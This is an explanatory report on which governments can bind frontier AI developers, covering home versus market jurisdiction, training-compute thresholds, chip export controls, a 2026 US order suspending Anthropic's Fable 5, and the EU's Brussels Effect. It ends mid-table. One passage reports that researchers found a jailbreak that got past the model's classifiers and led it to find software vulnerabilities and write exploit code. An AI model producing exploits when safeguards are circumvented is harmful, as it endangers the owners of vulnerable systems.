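# Which government regulates frontier AI: national rules, their reach abroad and international agreement

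## Where frontier developers are, and how a government gains authority over them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks. The few companies that train them, called frontier developers, nearly all have their headquarters in the United States or China. Their customers live almost everywhere, as do the people a faulty or misused model could hurt. Only a few governments can make a frontier developer obey a rule, so the others must find less direct ways to protect their citizens.

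OpenAI alone serves around one billion users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. But only 32 countries host data centres fit for advanced AI development and more than 150 have none, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

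A jurisdiction is a territory with its own powers to make and enforce laws, such as California, the United States or the European Union. Lawyers also use the word for the authority itself. A developer's home jurisdiction is where it has its headquarters, staff and main assets. A market jurisdiction is one where it sells or offers its models without being based there.

### The companies and their machines

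The table lists leading developers by headquarters. It also gives the computing capacity each developer used at the end of 2025, where Epoch AI has published an estimate. Capacity is measured in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

| Developer | Headquarters | Capacity, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco, California | 1,743,000 |
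| Google DeepMind | London; parent company in Mountain View, California | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | San Francisco, California | 1,190,000 |
| Meta | Menlo Park, California | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | United States; parent company SpaceX in Texas | 615,000 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Hangzhou, China | no estimate in this series |
| ByteDance, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | Beijing, China | no estimate in this series |
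| Mistral | Paris, France | no estimate in this series |

These are medians with wide margins (Google DeepMind's true figure could be between about 1 million and 2.5 million), so the order at the top is uncertain, though the developers' locations are clear. Investment follows the same pattern. California received $218 billion of the $285.9 billion in private AI investment in the United States in 2025, as The Next Web (2026) reported from Stanford University's annual AI Index. China is the only other country with a group of developers near the frontier. The same index counts 50 notable models from American companies in 2025 and 30 from Chinese companies, twice the Chinese figure for 2024. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese model by only 2.7% in March 2026.

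The computing hardware is even more geographically concentrated than the companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The next table compares the five largest known sites by power with a large Chinese one.

| Site | Place | Owner | Power for computing | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
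| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Horinger | Hohhot, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 |

The American figures come from Epoch AI's data centre database and the Chinese ones from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. They go out of date quickly. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. The figures are also estimates, based largely on satellite images and permits, and about a fifth differ from the true power by more than a factor of 1.4. China's national total is also incomplete, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI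 Chip Owners explorer* leaves out smuggled chips and the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The owner column matters for regulation because a government with no authority over a developer may still have authority over the company that owns the hardware the developer uses. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, and Oracle owns the Abilene site, which OpenAI uses. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on.

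### Four points of contact

A government can bind a developer only through something within its reach: the company and its staff, the market where it sells, the chips and data centres it uses, or harm on the government's own territory.

A government has the most authority over a developer when the company and its staff are in its territory. It can order directors to hand over documents, inspect the offices, question engineers under oath, forbid a release, and take unpaid fines from the company's bank account. It needs a statute that authorises these steps, and many governments have not passed one. The powers can apply before a model has any customers, so they extend to internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company. The government cannot search a building or question an employee in another country on its own, although it can order a parent company at home to produce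 records held abroad. Authority over Google DeepMind is split, because British officials can enter its London offices while American officials have jurisdiction over the parent company and its main assets.

A government can regulate a developer based abroad by controlling access to its own market. It can demand documents as a condition of sale, fine the company, order a model off the market and seize local assets, such as bank balances or payments due from customers. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. This leverage depends on how much the company wants to keep its customers there. Without help from the developer's home government, the regulating government cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, collect a fine larger than the assets within its reach, or stop the company from training a model and using it in-house.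 Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are even harder to control because copies stay in circulation after the developer leaves the market.

Data centres are attractive to regulators because they are large, need a great deal of electricity and do not move. The host government can inspect the building, refuse a permit or a grid connection, seize hardware, or order the operator to cut off a customer. There are few major operators, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together holding an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. A government whose companies make the chips can also use export controls, which require a licence before goods go abroad. But an inspector can learn little about what the machines compute unless the operator or the customer opens its records. And because a finished model is a file, a copy can cross the border,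 and the host government then needs another state to act against it.

The remaining point of contact is harm on a government's territory. Every government can act on this, including the 150 or so without a suitable data centre. After the harm has occurred, a government can prosecute a person who misused a model there, let victims sue the developer, and order local internet providers to block the service. Police who want the developer's logs will often need the company's voluntary cooperation or a request to its home state under a legal assistance treaty, and if a suspect is abroad, the government has to request extradition.

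### Writing a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers distinguish two kinds of power to regulate. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make rules that apply to someone, and states often extend it to foreigners whose conduct abroad has effects at home. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to make that person comply, and it is mostly limited to the state's own territory. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice stated that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission.

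A dispute over online auctions shows the gap between ordering a foreign company to act and enforcing the order. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo, a California company, to keep French users away from sales of Nazi memorabilia on its American website, and threatened a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day of delay. Yahoo asked a federal court in California for protection. In 2001 that court held that the American guarantee of free speech barred enforcement of the order in the United States, but in 2006 an appeals court dismissed Yahoo's suit without deciding whether the order could be enforced. The French groups that had won the order never collected the penalty. Yahoo had already banned most such items from its auctions, but said the order was not the reason.

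France had made a rule that applied to a foreigner but could not, by itself, enforce it in California. Any regulator that fines a developer with few local assets will face the same difficulty. Courts generally decline to enforce another country's fines unless a treaty requires it, though they more readily recognise foreign judgments that award damages to a private person.

### One model, four places

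Suppose a California company trains a model in a rented data centre in Texas and sells access to it in France. The company has no office or customers in Australia. A man in Melbourne uses the model through a French account to break into a hospital's computers.

During training, the US federal government could act against both the company and the machines if a statute authorized it. California can give orders to the company. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier developer as one that "trained or initiated the training" of a large enough model, as quoted in Wharton's *SB 53*, a commentary from the University of Pennsylvania's business school. This definition depends on who did the training, regardless of where the servers are. Texas has authority over the building and the power line. European officials' only leverage is the company's hope of selling to Europeans later, and Australian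 officials have none.

Once the model goes on sale in France, the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, can ask for documents, impose a fine or restrict the model's sale. French courts can hear claims from French customers. If the Commission orders the model off the market, the company can still run it in California, where only American authorities can act against it.

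After the break-in, Australian police can arrest the man, and French police can question whoever opened the account. The hospital can sue the developer in an Australian court, if the court accepts the case, but must then persuade an American court to enforce the judgment. The company controls the safeguards that failed, and Australia, where the harm occurred, has the least power to make it repair them. An order to do so carries most force if it comes from the US federal government or California. The European Commission can also press for the repair as a condition of staying on sale in Europe.

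### Training compute as the test of coverage

Authority over a developer does not yet settle whether a given law covers its model. Legislators have mostly drawn that line by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into the training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for decimals. It is a count, not a speed. For a standard language model a common approximation is

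C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 stands for two operations per parameter and token when the model makes a prediction, and four more when the training procedure corrects it. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's list of large models has the same figure.

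That number falls between the two main thresholds. Under the AI Act, a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to be a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. SB 53 starts at 10^26, counts later fine-tuning towards the total, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10^26. So if the company in the example had used 5 × 10^25 operations, the European rules for systemic risk would cover its model, but its home state's law would not.

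Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations greatly reduces the number of models covered. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25, including French, Chinese and Saudi ones. Only two have numerical estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4, and both are American. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an Australian commentary from the United States Studies Centre, counts three models that qualified when California's governor signed SB 53 that September. Epoch AI projects that the number will grow, and concludes that regulators must either cope with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. Hardware is not a major obstacle to that growth. If an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that, even Huawei's Horinger site would pass 10^26 in roughly five weeks.

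Compute is also an imperfect sign of danger, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that spends extra computing time on each answer, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, and almost certainly used far less than 10^26 operations in training. Similarly, DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, according to Stanford HAI, yet no DeepSeek model is among the 33 on Epoch AI's list.

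It is also unclear what computing should count toward a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a training run that crashed and was restarted. Two jurisdictions with the same threshold could answer these questions differently and so disagree about whether a model exceeds it. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather cover companies by their spending, for instance those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, because budgets change more slowly than training methods and are easier for a generalist to understand.

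Either test depends on the developer's own records. Outsiders can only estimate the figures. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4 between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so it could fall on either side of California's threshold. The developer's home government can compel it to hand over the records, while a government that controls only access to its market can require them as a condition of sale but will find it harder to check what it receives.

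### Spillover, and the positions on who should act

Yahoo's ban on Nazi memorabilia raises the possibility that a rule can change what happens abroad even where nobody can enforce it. Regulatory spillover is a change in conduct or law outside a jurisdiction caused by that jurisdiction's rule. De facto spread occurs when companies apply the rule in places where it does not bind them, usually because a single product or procedure costs less than several. De jure spread occurs when other legislatures adopt rules modelled on that jurisdiction's law. The United States Studies Centre reports that Governor Gavin Newsom encouraged other jurisdictions to use SB 53 as a blueprint, which would be de jure spread.

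Both definitions require a cause, which makes spillover hard to show. A developer that tested its models for dangerous capabilities before any law required it has not responded to a law. It also matters how a government gets its power over companies. Wharton compares SB 53 with California's car emission standards, which became national benchmarks in practice. California's power over carmakers came from its car market, which no manufacturer wanted to lose. Its power over AI developers comes largely from so many of them being based there; Wharton puts the number at 32 of the world's top 50 AI firms. A San Francisco company that obeys a California law is complying at home, so its foreign customers may benefit even though no rule has spread abroad.

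These differences in reach lead to recurring disagreements about who should regulate. Supporters of home-government regulation want the main rules to come from the authority that can inspect and command a developer before it releases anything. Others look to a large foreign market, above all the European Union, because developers will accept its conditions to keep their customers there. Within the United States, some want the states to keep legislating while Congress does not, and others want a single national standard to displace state law. People who put competitiveness first warn that a country that burdens its own developers gives foreign rivals an advantage. Advocates of international agreement respond that no government holds all four points of contact over every developer, so countries must share the important rules and help each other enforce them.

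## The case that the developers' home government matters most

Supporters of home-government regulation argue first that the home government can act sooner. It has direct authority over the developer, so it can intervene before a release, while a foreign regulator usually has to wait for a sale. By then some harms are hard to undo, such as the theft of a model, which nobody can recall.

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, names California and the US federal government as the jurisdictions with the greatest capacity to bind frontier developers. California's SB 53, for example, bars employers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger. A foreign parliament could pass the same rule, but it could not make a San Francisco company rehire an engineer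 it had fired for making such a report.

The same reasoning leads some people who work on AI governance to give the European Union a low priority. They argue that the EU is not an AI power, so European law will do little to make the most dangerous systems safe if those systems come from American or Chinese companies. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the EU also has leverage over those companies through access to its market.

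### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used its power over Anthropic, a US company, more abruptly than almost anyone had expected. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defending computer systems, and Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round such safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

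After the government learned of the Amazon report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model unless the company obtained a licence. Anthropic complained in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

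Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for something the published rules would let it export freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly, usually to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese buyers with suspected links to weapons programmes. This one covered every foreigner in the world. It could cover foreigners in California because American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore needed a licence to release the technology to a Canadian engineer at its head office, just as it did for a customer in Toronto.

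Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

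Both grounds required a new reading of the law. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends text to a server and gets text back, and no copy of the model crosses a border. Commerce had advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software of this kind was not an export. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for treating a model itself, rather than its parameters or source code, as controlled technology.

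Anthropic's engineers then met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Spencer Fane lists three commitments from Anthropic that Lutnick recorded in return: to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic broke them or circumstances changed.

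### Speed, reach and due process

Supporters of home-government control have a very clear example of a developer obeying its government. Within hours of receiving a letter of a few pages, Anthropic withdrew a product in every country, though by its own count the product had hundreds of millions of users. Less than three weeks later, the product returned with a changed safeguard that also applied to foreign users.

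The Fable 5 order is weaker evidence that a home government can act before release, which is the main attraction of home control. The order came three days after launch. American and British government testers, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards in the preceding weeks, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Early access therefore did not ensure that officials would object before launch. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, is better evidence. OpenAI showed the government what the model could do before launch and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with officials.

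Export law is also a poor substitute for a safety law. It restricts access by nationality but leaves the company free to train the model and let its American staff use it. The worldwide shutdown happened because Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality, and that could change. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider internal controls on the nationality of AI users. With such controls, the same order would leave a dangerous model available to Americans, including criminals.

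It remains disputed whether this model was dangerous enough to justify the order. Anthropic reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If so, the order withheld from foreigners a capability they could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. On the government's side, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control office, told a congressional committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed the order, and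 said that the law did not require them to.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked in a letter of 18 June whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had first received the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

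Those questions were more pointed because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then declared it a "supply chain risk". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its models were. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, treats singling out one company as an arbitrary use of power. Without published reasons or a common standard, outsiders cannot tell a safety measure from a reprisal, and rival developers do not know what they must do to avoid the same treatment.

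Anthropic wants a government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A home government could act quickly and still follow a set procedure. Aviation and medicines regulators, for example, can ground an aircraft or recall a drug at once under published rules, with an appeal afterwards. The United States had no such statute for AI models in June, so officials used the closest power they could find.

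### Dependence abroad

Foreign governments had no say in the order and no warning of it. Europeans had worried for some time about a "kill switch", the American government's ability to cut them off from American AI. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes the order as, in effect, the first use of that switch. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the order to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026). A European Commission spokesman responded more mildly, telling Euronews that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (quoted in The Decoder).

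Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, expect lasting damage. They argue that when a government shows it can end access overnight, every foreign customer learns that depending on American AI is a risk. The easiest alternatives, they say, are Chinese open-weight models. They point to the Chinese developer Z.ai, which released a new model the day after the order and advertised access without borders. But Z.ai cannot have trained that model overnight, so the order can have affected only the release's timing and marketing. It will take longer to see whether customers have moved. Still, each use of the power gives foreign customers a reason to move out of its reach, which bears directly on the case for home control.

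### Control over chips

The argument from physical control also applies to foreign developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, because the United States can restrict chip exports. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers want, is an American company.

The present system began on 7 October 2022, when Kessler's office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. A year later it barred shipments of the chips to third countries for companies headquartered in China. Chinese companies could still rent the chips, and they used them over the internet through data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries that had bought them.

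On 16 November 2026 the bureau released a rule to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how it works. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The unit of measurement is total processing performance, or TPP:

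TPP = 2 × M × b

where M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions a second, and b is the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 does about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 15,832. The limit is 12 million, the equivalent of 758 H100s.

That is a low limit. At the working speed assumed earlier for Huawei's Horinger site, 758 H100s would take about a year to reach the AI Act's training threshold and more than ten years to reach California's. The rule therefore applies to Chinese customers that rent far less computing power than a frontier training run requires.

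The seller must also obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its own customers. If the data centre refuses, the bureau presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The rule also applies after the sale. A Malaysian operator that bought its chips years ago needs American permission before it starts serving a Chinese company above the limit, and operators already doing so have 90 days to get a licence, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explain. The rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips.

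This is a long reach for a government with no inspectors of its own in Malaysia, and it relies on the operator's wish to keep buying American chips. The bureau can add a company to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to that company. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bureau did this on 23 November to Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The legal basis is open to the same doubt as that of the order to Anthropic. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau itself had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new power, and that the bill is still not law.

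The United States has meanwhile loosened its policy on the chips themselves. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell certain advanced chips to China and began deciding case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, and Nvidia has since halted sales of the main model. Graylin and Rosenwasser consider the controls a failure because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while they were in force. That comparison cannot show whether the controls failed, because nobody knows how good the Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips.

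The more important limitation for model safety is that these rules determine who gets computing power but not how they use it, so a licensed buyer does not have to test its models.

A proposal for the European Union would add such conditions. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Under the proposal, the EU would allow ASML to service a chip factory only if its chips go exclusively to AI companies that follow the EU's safety rules. The factories would need ASML's engineers to keep their machines running, so they would pass the condition on to chip designers, who would pass it on to cloud companies and developers. The EU would gain authority over developers in California and Hangzhou without a treaty, even if those developers did not want to sell to Europeans. A developer that moved to a more permissive country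 would still need the chips.

The plan has practical weaknesses. The Dutch government, not the EU, decides on ASML's export licences. A factory in Taiwan cannot check what AI models its customers' customers train. Chips already in use would keep working, so the pressure would build slowly. ASML might threaten to move some of its work abroad, although the move would take years.

The United States could also retaliate, or claim the same control for itself. Its export rules already apply to some chip-making equipment produced abroad, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added to them. Europe's control is real, but using it to set safety rules for American companies would mean a confrontation with Washington.

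### Power without will

A government that can act may choose not to. Singer and Phillips-Robins name the US federal government as one of the two authorities that matter, but they wrote in October 2025 that it had largely declined to act. Most of what it has done about safety since then depends on the companies' consent.

Developers have voluntary agreements that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, test their models before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites them to give the government access up to 30 days before a launch and to choose early users together with officials. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Spencer Fane quotes it. It also gave security officials 60 days to design classified tests that determine which models it covers. Six technology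 companies promised internal controls and outside auditors in a White House accord in September 2026, but that accord is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Supporters of home control answer that these arrangements are less voluntary than they look. When a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, is consistent with this view. After that order, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the testers, and computing power for joint research.

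A threat of this kind gives the government unreliable influence, because it works only while companies believe that officials will carry it out and that the courts will let them. The Next Web reported that Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5, sued over the June order on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. The threat also comes with no standard for what makes a model safe, so a developer that wants to avoid trouble has to please current officials, whose concerns may have little to do with the dangers that worry everyone else.

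The better reply is that a government's willingness to regulate can change much faster than the location of developers. California already has a binding law, and the American elections of November 2026 gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, though some may have been thinking of electricity bills. If Congress passes a statute, it will bind nearly all the leading developers outside China at once. Voters in Australia or the European Union cannot bring a laboratory within reach of their own police by electing a different government.

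China also shows that a home government can have both the power and the will to regulate AI. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, every AI service for the public must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. The assessment includes political censorship, so registration doesn't prove that a model is safe, but the system is a working requirement of approval before release.

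### Whose citizens come first

Even a willing home government answers to its own voters. The June order divided users by nationality and favoured Americans, regardless of how careful a user was. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that when Lutnick relaxed the order, more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were the first to regain Mythos 5. The chip rules also favour American users. Under the January 2026 conditions in the Federal Register, an exporter may send China no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers for use in the United States. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States.

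Defenders of home control reply that a model's safety, unlike access to it, is hard to reserve for one's own citizens, because developers usually sell the same model everywhere. Once Anthropic had trained its new classifier to satisfy American officials, it protected people in other countries equally. Governments' interests also overlap most on the gravest risks. An engineered disease would not stop at the American border, and a cyberattack on a European bank could soon cost American banks money. Foreigners therefore benefit when the home government makes developers guard against these risks, even if it does so for selfish reasons.

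This reply works for dangers that the home country shares, but it is weak where the harm falls mainly abroad. American officials have little reason to insist on safeguards in languages few Americans speak, or to deny their own military a model that is good at breaking into foreign networks. In cyber defence, safety also depends on who has access to a model. Defenders use Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in software, and for those weeks in June the American government decided whose defenders could use it first. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this gave Britain no say in the decision, and British users lost the model on the same evening as everyone else. A government that wants a say needs to offer something the developer would not want to lose, and most countries can offer only their customers.

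## The case that a large foreign market can set the rules

The European Union has about 450 million consumers, and a company that wants to sell to them has to follow EU rules. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that this lets the EU set standards for the whole world without anyone else's agreement. She called this power the Brussels Effect in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. The standards spread mainly de facto, because companies sell their European version everywhere, so customers in Brazil or Canada get the European standard even if their own governments never passed it.

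The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. Alex Engler noted in a 2022 Brookings analysis, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, that many websites adopted the GDPR's consent requests for all their visitors. Bradford wrote in 2023 that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". Crum (2025) quotes and disputes this prediction in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*.

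### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford treats a large market as one of five conditions for a government's rules to spread abroad. The others are a regulator with the capacity to write and enforce good rules, standards stricter than those elsewhere, inelastic targets (companies or customers that cannot escape the rule by moving) and non-divisibility, which means that a company cannot cheaply make one version for Europe and another for everyone else. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies a broadened form of these conditions to AI.

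Europe's market is large enough to matter to a frontier developer, though its exact size is uncertain. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more. The 15% figure is the EU's share of world GDP, while estimates based on AI spending and software sales are about 20% and 22%. The amount of money at stake in Europe affects whether a company stays there, and Europe's share of its total sales affects whether it changes its products everywhere. For EU rules to spread, the company must also sell across borders. EU rules on chemicals spread because multinational companies dominate that industry, but EU rules on metals did not, because most metal companies sell close to home. The leading American developers resemble the chemical companies because they sell the same models in most of the world.

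The EU's capacity to regulate AI is less certain. Well-drafted rules cost less to comply with, but the Commission's first draft of the AI Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which no developer of a large model could deliver. The final text requires this only as far as possible. Enforcement of the GDPR has been mixed. Regulators have imposed very large fines, including €746 million on Amazon, but much of the work on big American companies falls to Ireland, where many have their European headquarters. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The AI Act avoids this bottleneck for frontier models by putting the Commission's AI Office in charge.

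A European rule can change conduct abroad only if it requires something that other jurisdictions do not. The AI Act's training-compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models. For the largest developers the difference is smaller, because California already requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Where the two laws overlap, the EU adds little, because a San Francisco company would have done the work anyway. China is stricter than both in requiring approval before launch, but Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that strict Chinese rules would spread in this way, because many global companies already sell a different product in China.

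The test of inelasticity favours Europe. Consumers do not move abroad for a better chatbot, whereas a hedge fund can move its assets when a country's rules become expensive. A developer gains nothing by moving its offices either, because the AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market. Siegmann and Anderljung also consider whether buyers can switch to other products, which Bradford's definition leaves out. This is mainly a problem outside Europe, where a developer that applies European rules worldwide must compete with rivals that don't. The problem is smaller when a few large companies all make the same choice, as Google and Facebook did when they applied the EU's voluntary code on online hate speech around the world.

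Most of the disagreement about AI is over non-divisibility, the condition that a company can't practically or affordably make different versions of a product for different markets. A developer that can cheaply make a separate version for Europe has little reason to change the versions it offers elsewhere.

### Leave, split or comply everywhere

A developer facing a new European rule can leave the market, make a separate version for Europe or apply the rule everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung analyse this choice by comparing profits. A simplified version needs four quantities:

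- R, the developer's revenue in the EU
- k, the cost of complying in the EU
- d, the cost of keeping a second version for the rest of the world
- w, the cost of applying the rule in the rest of the world as well

Ignoring the ordinary costs of serving customers, the developer's gain from Europe is

- 0 if it leaves
- R − k − d if it makes a separate version
- R − k − w if it complies everywhere

Complying everywhere is therefore better than making a separate version when w < d, and better than leaving when k + w < R. The Brussels Effect requires both conditions.

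The cost of a second version, d, includes duplicated engineering, extra paperwork for other regulators, and identifying which customers are in Europe. The cost of worldwide compliance, w, includes running the safeguard for more users and any sales lost because customers outside Europe like the product less. w can be negative if those customers regard European compliance as a sign of quality, because the developer then earns more by offering it to them.

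The figures below are invented and are in millions of euros a year. The developer in the first two rows earns 1,000 in the EU and 4,000 elsewhere.

| Case | R | k | d | w | Gain from a separate version | Gain from complying everywhere | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
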